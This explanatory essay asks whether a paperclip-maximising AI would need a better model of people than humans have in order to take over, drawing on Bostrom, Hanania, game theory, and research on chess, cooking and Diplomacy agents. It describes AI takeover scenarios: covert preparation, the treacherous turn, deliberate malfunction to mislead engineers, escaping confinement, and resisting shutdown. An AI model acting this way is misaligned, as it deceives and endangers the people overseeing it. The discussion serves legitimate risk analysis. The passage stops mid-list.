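# Could a Paperclip Maximiser Outpredict People? Human Modelling and Linear Extrapolation in Arguments for AI Catastrophe

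## The paperclip maximiser and the objection that it would have to understand people

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI risk use it to stand for any capable system that pursues its goal without regard for people. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper on superintelligence. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

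The paper mentions paperclips twice. Bostrom first uses them as an example of how different a machine's motives might be from ours. A superintelligence could have an entirely arbitrary goal and resist every attempt to change it. He later uses them to illustrate an accident, in which a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal system and the machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the sentence that Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes from the book, the machine also converts large chunks of the observable universe.

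Asking for fewer paperclips does not obviously help. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an interview from the time of the book, Kathleen Miles asked Bostrom about a limit of 100 paperclips a day for ten days. He answered that the AI would maximise the probability of having made exactly the right number. It could recount them or build a better counting apparatus, perhaps one the size of a planet, because each step would make it slightly more certain. According to *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group's summary of the book, Bostrom calls such cases "infrastructure profusion", where the AI redirects most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at human expense.

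Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credit the first mention of the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rather than to Bostrom. Yudkowsky mentioned it on the Extropians mailing list. They add that many readers took it as a warning that someone would give a machine a foolish instruction. But Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people try to give the AI one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to those people.

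Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* also gives the most exact definition. The agent has a utility function U, a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. U is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent takes the action with the highest expected U among those it has evaluated. It need not calculate perfectly or consider every option. Any system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal is a goal-directed optimiser in this sense, whatever the goal.

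### Two ideas about goals

Bostrom stated the reasoning behind the example as two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore care only about paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked. Bostrom also allows exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

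The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means. Some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These are instrumental goals, and Bostrom lists five:

- staying in existence, so as to be around to work on the final goal
- keeping the final goal unchanged, since an agent that stops caring about paperclips will make fewer of them
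- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

He adds qualifications that popular versions tend to leave out. An agent that would need a lot of resources to turn raw matter into useful infrastructure may not find expansion worthwhile, and an agent with rivals of similar power faces strategic complications that he says nobody yet fully understands. He also thinks an observer could predict a superintelligence's instrumental goals but not its particular actions.

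The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objects that stories of machine takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is over whether a machine with no desire for dominance would still have a reason to take control. According to the convergence thesis, it would, because control is useful for making paperclips.

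### Where people enter the story

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention people, but they matter to the maximiser because they affect how many paperclips there will be. In the interview with Miles, Bostrom says the AI would do better without people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, add a third reason. People would not want to give up the resources they depend on, which the machine could use, and a capable machine would recognise this and treat them as a threat to its goal.

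A machine could have a reason to remove an obstacle without being able to remove it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, therefore lists a separate premise alongside the two theses. This premise, "Superpower", is that the machine is clever enough and well enough equipped to take control of anything on Earth it could use, people included. Bostrom argues for it in the sixth chapter of his book, where he names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises the chapter.

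| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
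| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Of Bostrom's six superpowers, social manipulation requires some way of predicting people, and so does strategising when the opponents are human. The other four depend on it less. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. But in his account an AI need not begin with all six, because one that was strong at AI research could use that skill to build the social skills it lacked.

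The takeover he sketches has four phases. First, researchers build an early AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. It then becomes the main force in its own improvement, which sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in capability. In the third phase, the AI prepares covertly by drawing up a long-term plan, behaving agreeably and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

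The AI would need to know the most about people during the covert phase. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. In one variant, the AI deliberately malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way. The engineers shut it down, study the failure, believe they have learned something and place more trust in their next system, which has a similar goal. To plan that, the AI would have to foresee what experts would conclude from evidence it had planted. Bostrom had already suggested in the 2003 paper that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might persuade its handlers to release it. He mentioned "preliminary experimental evidence" for this, citing one web page by Yudkowsky.

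Other versions require much less insight into people. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligence that uses weapons it has invented to kill other agents or block their interference. Multicore and colleagues describe a route without an intelligence explosion, in which an AI of middling general ability uses some fairly narrow trick to take over the rest of a society already run largely by machines.

### Hanania's objection

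Richard Hanania, a political scientist and essayist, stated the sceptical case most clearly in his essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party), published no later than February 2023. He opens by saying that his confidence in the argument is "pretty low", that he is a complete novice on AI, and that he is publishing to find out where he is wrong.

Hanania challenges the assumption that more intelligence keeps bringing more ability. He reads the thought experiment as placing minds on a continuum: a fly with an IQ of 4, an ape at 40, an ordinary person at 100, a genius at 160, and a superintelligence at a thousand or a million. On this view, flies do little, apes control a patch of forest, people build cities, and a superintelligence enslaves humanity.

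Hanania argues against this that returns to intelligence diminish, because some problems are too easy for extra intelligence to help and others are too hard. Once a mind can grasp that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer adds nothing. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80 when asked how the United States could bring democracy to China, but he doubts that an IQ of 160 improves much on 120. He thinks the same of forecasting world GDP in 2250. Some aims are beyond any intelligence, such as getting Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania thinks people overrate intelligence because they focus on the narrow band of tasks that some humans can do and others cannot.

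Taking over the world seems to Hanania like one of the very hard problems. He illustrates this with a deliberately absurd plan in which the machine ensnares the governor of California through a woman whose Instagram feed it has manipulated, wins over rural states with a hologram of a super-Trump, and works up from there to the federal government. Each step depends on predicting how particular people, or large numbers of them, will respond.

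Hanania dismisses the idea that a machine could work out a successful plan from the laws of physics, and considers whether it could find one through simulation. His precedent is chess and Go, where programs overtook the best humans by simulating enormous numbers of moves, either by searching ahead from the current position or by playing whole games against themselves. He argues that this worked because in chess "the simulation and the game are the exact same thing". The rules fix every legal move and its result, so whatever a program learns on its internal board holds on a real one. A simulated world might not match the real one, so its builder would have to test it against reality. Hanania says this would require the control over reality that the machine is still trying to get. But a forecaster can also test a model by watching what happens, without controlling anything.

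He doubts that the model could be good enough in any case. He writes that epidemiologists could say little about the course of Covid except that cases rise and fall in waves, and that scholars of international relations mislead themselves by treating states as single rational actors. He takes from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* the claim that a system's complexity grows exponentially as its variables grow linearly, until prediction fails. He illustrates this with a party, where three guests form 3 pairs and six guests form 15. But n guests form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which grows roughly with the square of n and so more slowly than an exponential. The number of possible subgroups of guests would grow exponentially. Whether such limits would stop a forecaster who only needs to beat other forecasters is a separate question.

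Hanania then considers whether the machine could succeed without a master plan. It could first manipulate a few people into not turning it off, then gain control of the company that built it, and afterwards take opportunities as they come, outsmarting whoever stands in the way. He replies that the opposition gets harder at every stage. A machine that can fool some engineers may not be able to take over a state, and even one that can take over a state may not be able to take over the world. Delay also gives people time to adjust and to build other AIs to oppose the first. He suggests that a machine clever enough to see all this might settle for making its company more efficient, as its creators intended.

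The economist Tyler Cowen largely agreed with Hanania's essay in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023) and called its argument Hayekian. Friedrich Hayek had argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. A commenter on Hanania's essay disagreed, arguing that a machine able to engineer a deadly contagious disease could subdue humanity by brute force and would not need subtle manipulation.

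### Three claims, and three kinds of line

The objection combines three claims. A human model here means whatever a system uses to predict what people will do, whether an explicit theory or patterns learned from data.

1. To manipulate or defeat people, an optimiser needs a better human model than people have of one another.
2. No machine could get such a model.
3. The belief that a machine could get one rests on extending a line.

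These claims need different evidence, and one can fail while the others stand. If weapons or speed can substitute for understanding people, then people's unpredictability doesn't protect them. A belief based on a bad extrapolation can still be true. "Better" can also be judged by two standards. Hanania writes of understanding mankind well enough to control it, which suggests a model of whole economies and political systems. Bostrom's superpowers are relative, so they depend on the margin over everyone else, even if everyone predicts poorly.

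"Linear extrapolation" is just as loose a phrase. Strictly, it means assuming that a quantity will keep growing by the same amount in each period, but critics of AI risk arguments use it for extending almost any pattern beyond the data. They have at least three patterns in mind.

Some arguments for AI catastrophe place minds on a single scale. Hanania lines up IQs from a fly to a superintelligence, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom similarly call human intelligence a small base camp on a vast mountainside. The objection is that minds do not lie on a single line, so "further up" may not refer to anything definite. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom instead pictures human minds as a tight cluster within a wide space of possible minds.

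Another kind of extrapolation extends a trend over time. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suppose that computing power keeps doubling in line with Moore's law, so that cheap hardware is already available when someone works out the software for general intelligence. Repeated doubling is an exponential trend, which looks straight only on a logarithmic axis. But Bostrom has also warned against extrapolation. In the 2003 paper he advises against predicting the arrival of superintelligence from the history of other technologies. In the excerpt on the treacherous turn, optimists expect the trend of smarter AIs being safer to continue, but it reverses.

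The last inference is from intelligence to power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans are dominant because their brains are cleverer, and that our fate would come to depend on a superintelligent machine as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that this inference is selective. He says a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity preceded humanity's great gain in physical power, but a much larger earlier increase brought no such gain. Bostrom expects the machine to be to us as a human is to a mouse, and Davis asks why it should not be as an elephant is to a mouse.

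## Whether an optimiser needs a model of people in order to defeat them

Hanania's first claim is that a machine must understand people better than they understand one another in order to beat them. This is false for at least one kind of contest. In a fair two-player zero-sum game such as chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player can know nothing about the opponent and still avoid losing on average. When the players can also gain from each other, that protection helps much less, and misjudging people leads to large losses.

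### What a player can secure without knowing the opponent

Take a game in which two players choose their moves at the same time. Either may choose at random, and a mixed strategy is a list of the probabilities with which a player picks each move. Let p be the first player's mixed strategy, q the second player's, and E(p, q) the first player's average winnings per round. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if the number of moves is finite, the game has a value v for which

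max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q) = v

The left side of the equation has the first player commit to p before the second picks the most damaging reply, while the right side has the second player commit first. The two sides are equal, so a player loses nothing by announcing the probabilities in advance, as long as the individual moves stay secret. The first player therefore has a strategy that earns at least v against every q. With enough computation, the player can find this strategy from the rules of the game, without any information about the opponent.

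In self-play, a program learns by playing copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that does not lose on average in a balanced game, whoever the opponent is. With enough computing power and memory, these methods could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game.

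In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0. A player can guarantee that average against any opponent by choosing each move at random a third of the time. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

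| Strategy | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Average against the most damaging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| Paper half the time, a random move otherwise | 0.125 | −0.5 |

Knowing the opponent's habit can gain a player 25 points over a hundred rounds. The player can be safe without that knowledge, and gives up some safety by using it. The guarantee also helps little when v is low. For example, a chess player with a bare king against a king and queen can usually only delay defeat.

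A strategy that guarantees not losing doesn't guarantee winning, and a strong program beats people mainly because they make mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples in which assuming that people play perfectly is harmless in a competitive game but harmful in a cooperative one. In each game, an AI chooses left or right, and then a person does. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the most damaging reply and goes right, where it is sure of at least 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, it gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The AI goes left, expecting the person to make the choice that gives them both 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1.

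Even a partner who makes no mistakes can be hard to coordinate with. Suppose two friends have lost each other in a town, and each can wait at the station or the market. Both score 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise. Either can secure an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin, whatever the other does. Getting the remaining 0.5 depends on knowing where the other will go, which can't be worked out from the rules because the two places are equally good. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, since agents that learned to talk only among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English.

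### Chess engines and human moves

Programs have played chess better than any person since about 2005, so chess offers a direct test of whether beating people requires predicting them. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from Lichess, a free chess site, to measure how often various programs picked the move a person had played. They made nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900. They left out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made in a rush at the end.

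Stockfish, then the computer chess world champion, matched the human move 33 to 41% of the time. Leela, which learns by self-play, reached 46% at best. Maia uses Leela's kind of neural network but was trained to predict the next human move, with a separate version for each rating band, trained on 12 million human games. It reached almost 53%, and each version did best on players near the level it had learned from. Searching ahead through continuations, which makes a program play much better, lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

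The engines' scores for predicting human moves are still far above zero. Many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece, which both a person and an engine will find. Strong versions of Stockfish predicted even weak players better than weak versions did. A system that knows what works therefore has part of a model of people without having studied them.

Prediction of human moves has improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicted the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on human-like game search, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. GPT-3.5, a general language model with no special training for the task, scored 53.7% on the same positions, though unlike Maia it had the earlier moves of each game. Monroe and colleagues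 also used Maia-3's design to make Leela stronger, and the new version beat Stockfish in tournaments. The same architecture can therefore learn to win or to predict people, depending on its training objective.

The best model of human chess play fails to predict about four moves in ten, and the engines that beat every human player don't use it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict when a person is about to blunder. An engine could use such a network to steer towards positions that a particular opponent finds difficult, much as one might play paper against someone who favours rock. This would help the engine win faster, but it would win without the network too.

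*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the chess comparison to people's predictions of an AI. We can't predict Stockfish's moves, but we can easily predict that it will win, and the page extends this to an AI steering the real world. Maia's results show that Stockfish doesn't need to predict our moves either. Both points apply to the real world only as far as it resembles chess.

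### Cooperating with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 points, which they share. The researchers trained agents for five kitchens by self-play, within a population of other agents, or alongside a program that imitated people. They built this program from recordings of people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and held back half of the recordings for testing.

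Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agents that had trained with the imitation scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Self-play agents had picked up rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another they expected everyone to circulate in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

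The imitation of human play was crude, and very poor in two of the kitchens, but training with it still helped overall. That counts against the strong form of Hanania's first claim. These agents needed some model of what people do in order to work with them, but that model was far less accurate than the one people have of each other.

Carroll and colleagues also suggested that agents trained in enough different kitchens might do well with people without any human data. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agents trained only by self-play, then cooked with 80 people in two unfamiliar kitchens. They outscored an established method that trains with a population of partners, but scored below E3T, which learns to predict its partner's actions and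 had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated Jha and colleagues' agents as better partners than E3T and collided with them less often.

Predicting the partner does seem to help. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in varied kitchens with AI partners of differing skill. They also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. With 73 human participants, the agent scored higher than all five methods they compared it with, including Jha and colleagues'. When they removed the prediction task from training, the agent worked less well with unfamiliar AI partners. They also found information about the partner's next action and skill level inside the network. So the agent had learned a model of its partners from other machines,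 and that model was useful with people. In a study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a similar benefit from practising with varied, imperfect partners.

Language models may not need special training of this kind. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to write programs that would cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, ordinary self-play agents averaged 172 points with themselves and 36 with agents from separate training runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 and 196.

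They also tried Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on agreed meanings for hints. One test partner was a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. An earlier specialist method scored about 5 points with this bot, and Claude's programs scored about 15. When the researchers gave Claude a written description of the conventions, its programs scored about 20, close to the 21 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

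The partners were all bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people in real settings. They also can't separate skill at the task from knowledge the models absorbed in training. That knowledge matters here because an optimiser built on a language model would start out with some model of people, whether or not anyone meant to give it one.

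### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines the two kinds of game. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and one player's gain is always another's loss. But players also need temporary allies to do well, because an attack often succeeds only if another player issues exactly the right supporting order. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

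*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player variant it defeated top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. But another program, trained specifically to exploit DORA, won 90.5% of their games. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that an unexploitable strategy exists, but in a game with more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn a learning system only approximates it, so the system can defeat top human players and still lose badly to an opponent trained against it.

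The seven-player game produced a different result. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier program that learned from records of human games. A player of average strength would score about 14.3%, one seventh of the total.

| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3 to 8% |
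| Self-play program that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA did poorly as the only DORA among human-like players, and even worse among copies from a separate training run, because it had learned just one of many workable sets of conventions. A human-like program playing with six DORAs did worst of all. The majority sets the conventions that a lone player has to follow to do well.

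The team's 2022 paper describes a remedy. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a program to imitate human players, and then gave each simulated player the adjusted score

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, u(π) is what it earns in the game, τ is the imitation of human play, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The weight λ sets how heavily that departure counts. A very large λ makes the player copy human play, and λ = 0 makes it play only to win. The agent, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of λ values, some of them high, but uses a low one itself. It therefore predicts largely human-like play from the others while playing harder to win itself. In 200 games with 62 human participants, with one program against six people in each game, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by rating.

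In the full game, players negotiate in private messages before each turn. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Cicero for this version and described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero infers from conversations what the other players believe and intend, uses this to plan its moves, and writes messages that serve the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

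In a game that depends on alliances, self-play alone wasn't enough among human-like opponents, while programs with a model of human play did very well among people. This supports a weaker version of Hanania's first claim, namely that some model of people is necessary. None of these programs had to understand people better than expert players do. Diplodocus combined a fairly good imitation of human play with much more calculation than a person can do.

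### From games to a conflict with humanity

A conflict between a paperclip maximiser and humanity would break several of the conditions behind von Neumann's guarantee. For example, it would involve many players. A machine could still work out what it could secure if everyone else combined against it, but the answer might be close to nothing, as it is for a Diplomacy player whom the other six have decided to eliminate. A machine planning to turn people against each other would need to predict whether they would combine. The number of players isn't decisive by itself, though. Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play also succeeded in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial.

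The theorem also assumes a complete list of moves and their consequences, which nobody has for a conflict with humanity. This is Hanania's point about simulation, and it limits the comparison with Stockfish, whose opponents can only make legal moves. A machine can't guard against a countermeasure it hasn't considered. But people can't list the machine's options either, so the lack of a complete list doesn't clearly favour one side.

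The conflict would also not be purely zero-sum. A maximiser, as Yudkowsky defines it, values only paperclips, so it gains nothing from human losses in themselves. While it still depended on power stations and chip factories, it would share our interest in keeping them running and in avoiding a nuclear war. Shared interests make both bargains and threats possible. Both depend on what the other side will accept or believe, which can't be worked out from the rules of the game.

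The experiments on cooperation are most relevant to the early stages, when the AI in Bostrom's account still has to behave as its makers expect. A self-play agent that blocks its partner's way would struggle then. But the people in Carroll and colleagues' study learned to work around the agents' odd habits. Developers who want a system to succeed may be just as accommodating, in which case its model of people would not need to be as accurate.

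Still, none of the cooking agents needed to hide its aims. To appear helpful while preparing something else, a machine must predict what people will notice, and Overcooked doesn't test that. Cicero comes closer, since it negotiated with rivals, but everyone in Diplomacy expects to be double-crossed. Jha and colleagues say it is unclear whether methods like theirs could produce a machine able to harm strangers in a wide range of situations.

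### Routes that need little psychology

One reply to Hanania is that an optimiser could rely on advantages other than predicting people, such as speed. In rock-paper-scissors, a player fast enough to see the opponent's hand before choosing wins every round without predicting anything. That earns 1 point a round against anybody, four times the gain from correctly modelling the rock-heavy player. A machine that could watch people closely and act before they responded would likewise have less need to predict their actions.

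Technology can work in a similar way, because a weapon that affects everyone doesn't depend on how any particular person thinks. The commenter who answered Hanania with the example of an engineered disease had this in mind. Money works too, since an employer needs to know roughly what wage will attract a welder, but not the welder's hopes or politics. And a machine that can run many copies of itself can get help without recruiting people. Chirra and colleagues cite an OpenAI effort in which about 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

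The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that such advantages add up to control. They accept that AI may come to surpass people at hacking, technology research and economic production, three of Bostrom's superpowers. But they point out that these are the skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually run companies or countries. They are openly sceptical about social manipulation, and compare it to talking a dog out of a bone, where being much cleverer than the dog doesn't help much. (Experiments on persuasion test this more directly.)

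Barak and Edelman support the point with test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, but earned only a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. The figures suggest that other things matter more for getting to the top of a human organisation. They are much weaker evidence about a machine with abilities outside the human range, or one that doesn't need anyone to appoint it.

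A stronger objection is that even plans that seem to avoid people depend on human institutions. Barak and Edelman note that a takeover plan might involve setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing. A machine with a design for a weapon would still need premises, equipment and materials, and any supplier, bank or inspector it dealt with could become suspicious. It might need little understanding of psychology once it had released an engineered disease, but it could need a fair amount to get that far.

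How well an optimiser would need to model people depends on the institution. Winning an election requires predicting millions of voters, and Hanania's plan to ensnare the governor of California requires an intimate understanding of one man. Ordering laboratory equipment requires much less, because contracts and standard procedures make businesses predictable. For many steps, an optimiser would need to understand people about as well as a competent office manager does. It would be harder to keep the steps from looking alarming when taken together, especially if experts are watching.

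Barak and Edelman also argue that people facing a scheming AI would have powerful AI tools of their own, built for limited tasks such as securing software. Chess gives some support to both sides. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of that kind since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, presumably because the human no longer improved the team's play. A person with a first-rate engine can still compete with another engine, but only by playing the moves their own engine recommends. Outside chess, that means trusting a system whose goals may be as hard to check as the opponent's.

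The program that learned to exploit DORA shows that a specialised tool can find weaknesses in a system that beats the best people, which is encouraging for people defending against a maximiser. But the program had a fixed copy of DORA to practise against and could play an unlimited number of games. People would have that advantage over a maximiser only if they had a copy of it and recognised the danger in time.

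Barak and Edelman argue that elaborate long-term plans generally bring little advantage in an unpredictable world. A reader of their essay objected that an AI would need to find only one plan that worked.

Institutions may also become less of an obstacle as machines take over their work. If software approves the orders, checks the accounts and runs the laboratory, an optimiser has to predict other machines more often than people. Multicore and colleagues' takeover scenario starts from such a society. In Diplomacy, a lone human-like player did far worse among six DORAs than a lone DORA did among human-like players, which suggests that people could fare badly after such a change.

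## Whether people and societies can be predicted at all

A paperclip maximiser that had to deal with people would need some model of them, and Hanania doubts that any machine could build a good enough one. Others have tried to turn that doubt into a general argument by appealing to chaos theory, the mathematics of complex systems, and the way extra skill seems to matter less in long-range decisions.

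### Pinball and the cost of looking further ahead

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group, works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three discs of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. There is no friction, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the discs for as long as possible.

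Imagine two balls moving towards a disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. If θ is the angle between the ball's path and the line from the disc's centre to the point of impact, the distance between the two paths when they reach the next disc is at least

2L · d / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L / R) · d = 5d

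So the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If d is 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the centre while the other missed. Better equipment can't prevent this, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that determining the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. This is irreducible error, which no forecaster could remove with the information available.

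By the same formula, if D is the largest acceptable error, a player can foresee about log(D/d) / log 5 bounces.

| Precision of the launch | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometre (about one atom) | 12 |

Making the launch ten million times more precise, from a millimetre to an atom, adds only ten bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that, in chaotic systems generally, the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision. Their standard example is the weather, where detailed simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess from the local historical climate. They also note that short-range forecasts appear to have improved linearly, and guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially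 harder problem.

This reasoning applies to people as much as to machines, yet some people are very good at pinball, as AI Impacts itself points out. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the table where it moves chaotically, and they look again before each shot. Sometimes the chaos can even be removed. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright.

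An argument from chaos alone would therefore rule out human planning as well as machine planning. To show that a machine couldn't outdo us, a sceptic would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the discoverable regularities. The pinball calculation doesn't establish this even for pinball, since AI Impacts allows that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat us at predicting the ball after eight bounces.

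### From pinballs to brains

Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) also looks for chaos in people. It reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly, and that small errors typically multiply within a second when the behaviour is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson conclude that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original's activity after about a second.

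The exact figure depends on how precise the copy is, as it does in pinball. But the conclusion would rule out one imagined method of manipulation, in which a machine simulates a particular person's brain, tries thousands of sentences on the simulation, and says whichever one worked best.

It is less clear how much this limits the prediction of behaviour. A driver can predictably stop at a red light even if their neurons fire in an unpredictable pattern. Heninger and Johnson accept that much behaviour is like this, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't chaotic or because the chaos averages out. They also point out that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, without simulating neurons. They suspect that beyond the first second or so, such rules of thumb may be the best model of a person that anyone can have.

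If they are right, a machine might have little room to improve on a perceptive person. But they don't measure how good the best rules of thumb could be. They suggest examining the most effective brainwashing people have done to each other, but say they have not examined it themselves.

Groups can be predictable even when their members aren't. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 3% chance of answering a fraudulent email, independently of the others. The sender can't predict who will answer, but can expect about 30 replies, and the number will usually be between 20 and 40.

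Heninger and Johnson warn that such statistics are not always stable, since they may themselves drift chaotically, or a system may settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it starts. Markets are also hard to predict because traders look for patterns and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. Similarly, the fraudster's email is likely to fool fewer people once newspapers have described it.

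### The claim that complex systems defeat all models

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go much further. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons and always will be:

1. Engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software.
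2. To do that, they would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

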